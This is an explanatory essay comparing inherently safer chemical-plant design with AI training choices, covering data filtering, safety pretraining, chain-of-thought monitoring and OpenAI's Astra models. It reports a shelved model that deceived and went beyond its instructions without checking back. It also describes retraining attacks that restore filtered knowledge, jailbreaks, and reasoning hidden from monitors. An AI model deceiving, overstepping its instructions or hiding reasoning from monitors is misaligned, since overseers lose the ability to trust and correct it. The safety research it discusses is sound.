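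State comparisons are even less informative. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places that required similar analyses, and concluded that a national rule would probably not work. In 2022, after hearing from New Jersey's regulators, it decided that the state had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later view is right, because a state that averages one accident a year has about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer in five years even if safety doesn't change.

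In 2026 the agency still called the data from New Jersey and Contra Costa County limited, but it now treats the lack of evidence as a reason to remove the duty. Regulators who insist on accident statistics before requiring a measure against rare disasters may wait a very long time. They could get useful evidence sooner by recording which hazards each review removed and how much material was involved.

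### Objections to a mandate

Opponents argue that there is no agreed way to measure inherent safety, so a company can't know whether it has complied. The EPA now makes a version of this argument, saying that an analysis of equipment failure and an analysis of sabotage, for example, could lead to different changes to the same process. This is a strong objection to making companies adopt the safest option, since even specialists' indices give conflicting results in close cases. It is a much weaker objection to making them consider alternatives and explain their choice, which requires no single score. However, a company can satisfy that requirement with a superficial review.

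Another objection is that a mandate could move a risk elsewhere, as can happen when a waterworks switches from chlorine to bleach. It could also create a new risk, because a redesigned process may have hazards that the analysis misses. New Jersey's officials took the problem seriously. Atay and Komosinsky (2012), in *Inherently Safer Technology Implementation*, set out to examine whether the first round of measures had shifted risks as well as reducing them. Supporters can reply that companies face the same problem when they change a process voluntarily, and that the analysis should include suppliers and transport. New Jersey's food plants were free to reject refrigerants that would have caused other harm. A strict duty to adopt safer alternatives would have to allow for such cases.

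Industry also objects to regulators second-guessing its chemistry, and the EPA agrees that owners are in the best position to decide. Owners do know their processes better, but those at Institute and Richmond didn't produce a complete, documented comparison of the alternatives. New Jersey's rule and the 2024 federal rule both leave the choice of chemistry to the company.

The EPA suggests that refineries required to assess and adopt alternatives to hydrogen fluoride might avoid considering expensive ones, even if those were more effective. They would have a financial reason to do so, since replacing or modifying a hydrogen fluoride unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million. The New Jersey refinery had no reason to hide its options because it could list two substitutes and then reject them on cost. Regulators may therefore learn more if they require refineries to report alternatives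 without having to adopt them, but this leaves the hydrogen fluoride in place.

The EPA prefers to inspect plants that have had accidents and, where necessary, require safer technology through enforcement, rather than impose a general duty. This spares well-run plants the expense. But inspections would usually begin after an accident, and a plant with a large hazard and a clean record might never be inspected. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) adds that the programme has few inspectors for the number of plants it covers.

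### Moving the duty to new processes

The 2026 proposal would apply to new processes in every industry in the programme's strictest tier, not just refineries and chemical plants. Companies would have to consider inherently safer options first, then passive, active and procedural measures. The EPA cites the National Research Council's view that the best opportunity to make a process inherently safer comes early in its design. Industry had made the same argument in earlier disputes, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

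The engineering argument supports requiring the analysis for new plants, but not necessarily dropping it for existing ones, which can still reduce stocks, simplify equipment and use better materials. The proposal would release about 1,500 existing plants from the analysis, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states and cities urged the agency to keep the 2024 duties for these plants. The Environmental Protection Network argues that the new version would hardly affect refineries, because the United States has not built one since 1977. That somewhat overstates the problem, since the proposal also covers new processes at existing sites, but it would exempt units that are already running.

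The EPA's proposal could also produce better records than New Jersey has, because the agency wants companies to report whether they considered substitution, minimization, moderation or simplification, what they adopted, and whether they rejected the rest because of cost or technical problems.

The proposal's effect would depend largely on when companies analyzed the alternatives. The proposal refers to the design phase but doesn't set a deadline before the concept freeze, and it places the duty within the rules on process hazard analysis. Many companies carry out process hazard analysis as a HAZOP, which needs detailed drawings. A company that waited until the HAZOP could document its alternatives after it had chosen the chemistry.

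## Experiments on when safety measures enter AI training

Nobody has directly measured how far early decisions determine a chemical plant's hazard, partly because no company builds the same plant several times to find out. AI researchers can run a similar experiment by training a model several times and introducing a safety measure at a different point each time. Experiments since 2025 suggest that keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data resists later tampering much better than suppressing it afterwards. The evidence that training for good behaviour also has to start early is more mixed, and few of the experiments changed only the timing of the safety measure.

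### How a language model is made

Developers first choose an architecture, including the network's structure and its number of parameters, which are the values the model learns. They then collect training data, mostly text from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it and acquires most of its knowledge and abilities. Many developers follow this with a shorter stage called midtraining, which uses better or more specialised text.

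The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), train it to prefer better answers to worse ones, or reward it for doing tasks well (reinforcement learning). Finally, they add safeguards around the finished model, such as software that blocks dangerous requests.

Training stages can differ greatly in size. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1% of the total.

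Choosing the pretraining data is roughly like choosing a plant's raw materials, and the safeguards around a finished model are added-on protection. Post-training is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but some of its effects are easy to undo.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from a model's training data so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning biology related to weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

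The filtering software searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and flagged about 8% of the pretraining text. One version of the filter removed everything it flagged. Another used a second program in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They compared the models trained on filtered text with unfiltered models given "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Filtering and circuit breaking both greatly reduced scores on questions about dangerous biology, with little effect on general abilities.

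When the researchers acted as attackers and retrained the models on biology papers, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

This is the best evidence that an early measure can do something a late one can't, at least with current methods. It resembles minimization, because the model holds less hazardous material, and Kletz's "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" describes it well. But the likeness fails in three ways:

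- *Users can supply the missing knowledge.* When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.
- *Attackers can put the knowledge back.* They would need good data, which may be the main obstacle. The set of biology papers in this experiment came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.
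- *Knowledge is only one of the hazards.* A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still deceive its users or pursue a bad goal with the knowledge it has.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic also filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while preserving useful abilities. This reduction still leaves much of the hazard in place.

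A filter can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

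### Why cleaner data can make behaviour worse

Researchers have also tried to shape a model's behavior from pretraining onward. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored training text by how well it matched human preferences and trained the model on the text and scores together. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. The resulting model also satisfied the preferences much better than one that was pretrained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned with the same kind of feedback.

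Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and tried several ways of dealing with the harmful part. After standard post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again:

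| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text added back in a rewritten form that explains the dangers | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

Rewriting resembles substitution because it replaces a hazardous raw material with a milder one that serves the same purpose. The second row shows where the comparison fails, since a model may need some experience of harmful text to learn what to refuse, while a plant that never handles phosgene doesn't need to recognise it.

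The warning tags in the last row are closer to added-on protection. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to that token. SafeBeam works like an alarm and an automatic shutdown, and anyone running their own copy of the model could turn it off.

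Maini and colleagues also compared using tags in pretraining with adding them only in post-training. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded against the first model and about 30% against the second. But the first model seems to have had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons too, while the second had ordinary pretraining, so timing can't explain the whole difference.

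These results seem to contradict the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. In support of this, they found that one of the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford's results also fit this explanation, since their filtered models knew little medicine but learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

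In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained on 8 million images, none of them unsafe, still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%, a larger increase than in models whose initial training data included some unsafe images. Filtering the pretraining data helped, but the later training reduced the benefit.

### Stories about AI

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or turn on people. Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave. They wrote scenarios in which an AI could, for example, design its successor to serve the developers' goals or to secretly serve the AI's own, and recorded how often each model chose the bad option.

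| Pretraining data | Bad choices, topics covered by the added stories | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included good stories made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

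Removing discussion of AI is again like minimization. Adding stories of good behaviour worked much better, but it has no close equivalent among the four principles, because all the bad examples stay in the data. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary data, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that models imitate the AI behaviour described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

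They then tried adding the good stories late. A model that received them throughout pretraining and midtraining made the bad choice 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model that received them only in a short extra stage at the end. The late version used about a tenth as much added text. It also lost slightly less general ability, dropping 2 percentage points on standard tests, compared with about 4 for the early version. Each version was trained only once, so neither difference is certain. But a developer who could get most of the benefit by adding a short stage at the end would have little reason to start again from the beginning.

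### Varying the starting point

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the methods from *Safety Pretraining* at different points in training. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. Others received them after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the last trained only on safe text throughout.

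With ordinary text generation, the models whose safety measures began 20% or 60% of the way through training were generally the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best in most tests, probably because the model had more time to learn what the warning tag meant. But when attackers added optimised strings of text to their requests, the later starts did better even with SafeBeam.

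Models that started earlier also saw more safety material. The model that began at 0% trained on the modified mix for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that began at 60% trained on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because more material did not consistently make a model safer. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

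In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the timing. They wrote a "constitution", a list of values for the model. Another AI then wrote short comments on about 10% of the training documents from the viewpoint of an assistant with those values. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Both models had exactly the same training text and post-training.

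The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often, although none of its training targeted those dilemmas. It also scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. But the late version was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests.

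The early advantage in values also persisted through further training on chemistry lessons. All the models got worse at following the constitution, but those with comments throughout stayed ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every model, whatever the timing. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in some of the original safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry lessons, brought the rate back to about 2%.

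In moral dilemmas, the benefit of the early choice depended on later training. Most of it disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers from existing datasets instead of answers in the same style as the comments.

| Experiment | Model size | Result of the timing comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Early tags much better | Probably the other safety data |
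| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Early slightly better after post-training | Ten times as much added text in the early version |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Depends on how the model generates text | Amount of safety data |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion | Early better for values, late as good or better against jailbreaks | The late version saw the commented documents twice |

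In all four experiments, the "early" version kept receiving safety material until the end of pretraining. The experiments therefore compare giving safety material throughout with giving it only late. None tests whether the effect of early safety material would last if developers then stopped adding it.

### How little it takes to override earlier training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether values from midtraining survive post-training that works against them. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained one model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

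When the charter and the lowest price conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the lowest price over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so someone who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

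The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples left out. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. When the researchers trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, the effect of midtraining fell from 34 percentage points to 8.

In this setting, a few clear examples near the end of training outweighed a large amount of earlier description. Modifications can cause a similar problem in chemical plants, as the bypass pipe at Flixborough showed. But a few examples can give a model a different goal, while a bad plant modification can't easily introduce a toxic intermediate that the chemistry doesn't produce.

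Midtraining is already late, so the experiment doesn't show whether values taught from the start of pretraining would have been equally fragile. Baines and colleagues also ran most versions only once and expect leading companies to have better methods. Still, other results are similar. By their account, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear when a model goes through post-training for reasoning, and found no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

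Midtraining looks better as a supplement to well-chosen post-training. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. However many examples were used, these models misbehaved less than models that were only fine-tuned.

### The case for acting later

Post-training can have broad effects of its own. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under pressure to misbehave. This is evidence that post-training changes more than a model's surface behaviour, at least for models that attackers can't retrain.

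Post-training is also quicker to revise. If a developer learns of a new dangerous topic after pretraining, a filter can no longer help that model. Chemical engineers face the same difficulty when they have to choose a route before they know all its hazards. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and a developer who changed the filter would have to repeat the run. Changing the post-training means repeating only the last part. This advantage is shrinking, however. Minder and colleagues note that some companies now use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

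Filters can also remove useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medicine only as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but their success shows how thoroughly a badly aimed filter could remove a subject people need. The biology behind vaccines overlaps with the biology behind weapons, so someone has to decide which material to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, the stricter filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the final stage as the more careful one.

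*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models trained with enough computing power can perform best when their training data isn't filtered. The result concerns filters that remove low-quality text to improve performance, so it doesn't show that removing weapons research is a mistake. But it suggests that discarding data broadly may make large models perform worse.

### From small models to large ones

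The models trained from scratch in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered half the questions on a standard test of hazardous biology. Most of the behavioural tests had the models choose between written options, because small models can't carry out long tasks reliably. Choosing the honest option in such a test is weak evidence of how a model would act as an agent with access to files and email.

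Two studies suggest that early measures may matter more in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily with size. In Minder and colleagues' work, the advantage of early measures in moral dilemmas rose from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one, so testing only the smaller model might have suggested that timing hardly mattered. But the second study compared only two sizes, and the larger model also had five times as much training text.

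The opposite may be true for filtering, because more capable models may learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, or work out missing facts from related science. They can also search the web, which can put the filtered information back in the prompt. Rathi and Radford found that even an inaccurate filter can work well if developers set it to remove more text, but this also removes more useful text. The model that stopped following its charter after 164 examples was the largest in any of these studies, so size alone doesn't make the effects of earlier training last.

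### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would give every model the same safety material the same number of times and vary only the timing. One model would receive it only in the first part of pretraining, one throughout, one in midtraining and one in post-training. The early-only model is the most important addition because it would show whether the effects of early exposure last without repetition.

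Researchers should keep the architecture, the other training text and its order, the total computing, the final level of ability and the rest of post-training the same across versions. Post-training should include the reinforcement learning that companies now use. Researchers would also have to account for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes in response to each example. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining and may raise it again for midtraining, so the same passage can have a different effect at different times for reasons unrelated to safety. Training some versions at a constant rate would show how much these changes affect the results.

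Each version would need several runs with different random starting values, at three or more model sizes. The researchers should choose the tests in advance and report knowledge, refusals and behaviour in realistic tasks separately, because the best timing has differed across these three measures. They should repeat the tests after harmless retraining, after a deliberate attack, and with dangerous information in the prompt.

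Even if the early version clearly won, the result would not show whether it was worth the cost. A second comparison should therefore give each approach the same budget and let the teams building the late versions spend what they save on better post-training. Halfway through, the researchers could announce a hazard that no team had planned for and see how much work each had to redo.

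## How AI developers make and revise early design choices

The models in these timing experiments were small and had no customers. For commercial models, the main evidence is what developers publish about their own decisions, along with press reports. This evidence suggests that AI developers repeat the chemical industry's pattern only in part. They reveal little about the safety choices they make before pretraining, and most of the checks they describe apply to models that already exist. However, they can discard a bad model far more easily than a chemical company can discard a plant. An architecture is harder to discard than a model, and in 2026 there was a public dispute over one.

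### What companies report about early choices

In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model with a model card, a document in which a company describes how it trained and tested a model. In the card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing a filter from its earlier model GPT-4o.

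Chen and colleagues filtered data at Anthropic as an experiment, so their work doesn't show what the company does with the data for the models it sells.

The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes development steps in an order that ICI's engineers would have recognised in 1978. The company pretrained the model on general-purpose data, then trained it on examples of correct refusals. Finally, it added filters that check what users send and a fixed prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy.

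Cost does not explain well why a large company would leave its training data unfiltered. Filtering took very little computing in *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, told Fortune that most academic groups can't afford to train models from scratch to test such methods, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. She thinks they keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright. O'Brien and colleagues say that some developers report filtering for safety, but none describe their methods.

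Outsiders therefore can't count how many companies filter, just as they couldn't count the chemical companies that reduced their stocks without telling anyone. A model card that doesn't mention filtering is weak evidence that the developer didn't do any.

### When the formal checks take place

OpenAI has published more about the timing of its checks. Its *Preparedness Framework* bases requirements on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, keeps this approach as its foundation. Two later documents, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* from September 2026 and *Managing frontier AI risk* from November, cover training and internal use.

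| Point in development | What OpenAI requires, does or proposes |
|---|---|
| Research | Contain models in sandboxes, which limit what they can reach |
| Before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Write structured safety documentation (a proposal) |
| Development, if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold | Put safeguards in place, whatever the plans for release |
| Internal use | Test alignment and monitor behaviour closely |
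| Before release, if the model reaches the "High" threshold | Reduce the risks sufficiently |

Every row concerns a model that already exists at least partly, so the company has already chosen an architecture and at least begun pretraining. The proposed documentation comes earlier than a pre-release test, but it still resembles a HAZOP more than a review of chemical routes.

This makes sense because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its training plan, whereas a chemist can see on paper that one way of making carbaryl involves methyl isocyanate. OpenAI wants the documentation to develop into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. It admits that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

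Smaller trials can provide some of the missing knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied models from smaller runs, which work like a pilot plant. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but used the time mainly to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which are added-on protections.

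### Visible reasoning depends on the architecture

One important safety property does follow from the design on paper. Current models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI read this text and flag signs of deception or sabotage.

About 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out the value of this text in a position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They begin with the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something. That number is its depth. Once the model has written a token, it can read it back and build on it, so the longest chain of reasoning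 is roughly:

sequential steps = depth × number of tokens written

A model with a depth of 100 could solve a problem that needs 80 sequential steps without writing anything. If the problem needed 150 steps, the model would have to write down an intermediate result, and if it needed 50,000, the model would have to write at least 500 tokens.

A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to, because training made it tend to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable than a need to write, since later training can change it. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text, and it may leave out something relevant. Models mostly use ordinary language because they were trained on it.

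In the terms of inherently safer design, a plain transformer is inherently safer with respect to long hidden reasoning because it can't do any, while the monitor that reads its text is an active safeguard. A model with this architecture can still have a bad goal, but its long reasoning has to appear in text that the monitor can read.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. If developers greatly increase reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, the model's reasoning may gradually become less readable. If they reward reasoning for looking good, it may become a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. They could also choose a different architecture. Researchers have built models that carry intermediate results forward as internal vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words, and such a model might not need to write out any of its reasoning.

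### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026, the risk from new architectures still looked remote. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, noted in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard architectures can't reason at length without writing out their reasoning. The Forum expected this to remain true in the near future.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that the model uses "recurrent depth". In this design, a model passes its work through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. This can give a company more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, but it also lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

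Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but replied that its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If GPT-4 had the hypothetical depth of 100, Astra's would be at most 200. Astra would still have to write at least 250 tokens to solve the problem that needs 50,000 steps, so it would be far from a model that reasons entirely in vectors. But it could now solve the 150-step problem without writing anything.

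Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Other critics were more concerned about the precedent of giving up any monitorability for performance than about the size of the step. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 position paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has himself warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

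OpenAI did publish the kind of result the position paper had asked for. In a passage of Astra's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company reports that its standard tests showed Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. This confirms a decline but does not establish that recurrence caused it.

Models of similar depth may also do different amounts of reasoning before they write, because a better-trained model may need fewer steps to solve the same problem. In November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined how each part of development affects monitorability (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They measured it indirectly, by how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. The table combines their results with one attempt at a remedy.

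| Choice | Reported effect | What a developer would have to do to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without writing | Pretrain a new model |
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | Better reasoning without writing | Accept a less capable model |
| Reinforcement learning | Can give more control over written reasoning | Repeat part of post-training |
| Training on text from other models | Can give more control over written reasoning | Replace the data and repeat that training |
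| Extra training for informative reasoning | Easier to monitor | Leave out the extra stage |

The second row fits the case for early choices least well. Predicting text is the whole purpose of pretraining, so no developer could preserve the property just by avoiding an unusual architecture. OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it calls both measures imperfect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects more evidence for the link and urges every leading company to publish its own figures.

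The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The last row of the table describes a retrofit. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of post-training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. This is good evidence that late training can restore a model's tendency to reason openly. But because the extra stage doesn't change the model's depth, it can't restore the need to reason openly.

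### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the day it published its proposal for safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

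This discovery came late, after OpenAI had trained the model and chosen a month for the launch, but before any customer had the model. By contrast, the drone company in Tan and colleagues' study found many of its defects only in service.

How late OpenAI discovered the fault depends on where in development it began. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. If OpenAI's reinforcement learning for such tasks also rewarded the model for carrying on without permission, the fault began late in development and the company caught it fairly soon after. If the fault came from the pretraining data, it went uncorrected through most of development.

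OpenAI quickly released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A chemical company that abandoned a finished plant would need years to build another. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only an improvement to its product.

The episode therefore shows that OpenAI found the problem late and still replaced the model easily, but it doesn't show that the underlying architecture or pretraining would be as easy to replace. Two months is little time to develop a new architecture and pretrain a leading model on it, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably reused much of the earlier work. If so, OpenAI redid the last part of the process, where the behaviour was easiest to change. The quick replacement also doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on the version it discarded.

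That September, OpenAI withheld one model because it behaved deceptively in tests, but released another that its tests showed was harder to monitor. The decisions are compatible, since deception is a fault in itself, while lower monitorability only makes faults harder to find. Chemical companies made a similar distinction when they repaired leaks promptly but kept large inventories.

### Cost and competition

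Edwards believed that inherently safer plants normally cost less over their lives, and that poor estimates hid the saving. Keeping an AI model's reasoning visible, by contrast, may cost more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes one way to do it, in which a developer uses a smaller model and lets it reason for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one's abilities and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing for each answer.

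That expense recurs with every question, and a company that accepted it alone would have to charge more or earn less than its competitors. An agreement among developers, or a rule that applied to all of them, might solve this problem, but a better estimate wouldn't. By contrast, the computing for a data filter is a small expense that a company pays mainly at the start.

Project schedules create the same pressure in both industries. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. A team working at that pace has as little time to compare architectures as Grossel's managers had to reconsider their chemistry, although it gets another chance much sooner.

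### What outlasts a model

The methyl isocyanate process at Institute ran for more than thirty years, partly because the owners had already paid for the plant. AI companies replace models within months, so money already spent on one model is a weaker reason to keep it. Customers who use a model over the internet can also switch to a new version without installing anything.

A model's underlying architecture lasts longer than the model itself. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it still dominates. Companies have since chosen chips, written software and trained staff to suit it. A developer who wanted a very different architecture would have to redo much of that work, and the new design might run poorly on existing hardware. This lock-in has so far mostly favoured safety, because the standard transformer is the design that has to write out long reasoning. If companies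 spend several years adapting their hardware and software to recurrent designs, lock-in could make it hard to return to the standard transformer.

Data pipelines, the software that collects and cleans training text, also stay in use from one model to the next. This helped when OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filter, because the company had to build it only once and the next team could adopt it without arguing for it again. A pipeline with no filter would probably be reused just as easily.

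Developers can't replace open-weight models as quickly as models that stay on their own computers. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. A mistake in pretraining could therefore last as long as anyone wants to use the model, so early choices matter more for open-weight models.

Mansfield and Cassidy's advice to think about the "plant after next" suits AI companies well. A chemical company might wait twenty years for another chance to use a rejected idea, while an AI company may start pretraining another model within a year. The company still needs someone to develop the idea in the meantime.

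### Credit for a missing capability

A protection-layer calculation gives little credit for removing a hazard that alarms and valves already control. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, give full credit for a capability the model lacks. If filtering keeps a model below the High threshold for biological weapons, the company doesn't need the safeguards that the threshold would trigger, and it saves their cost.

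This gives developers a reason to filter, but only if the tests are realistic. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on dangerous questions when the prompt supplied the missing science. A developer who tested a filtered model without web search, then sold it with web search, would overstate the product's safety, because users could retrieve the missing knowledge through search. For an open-weight model, the tests should also include deliberate retraining.

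Visible reasoning fits the idea of inherently safer design less neatly, because its value depends on what a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a way to count it in a safety case. A developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that the written reasoning can be monitored. With the first claim, the developer would get direct credit for a capability the model lacks.

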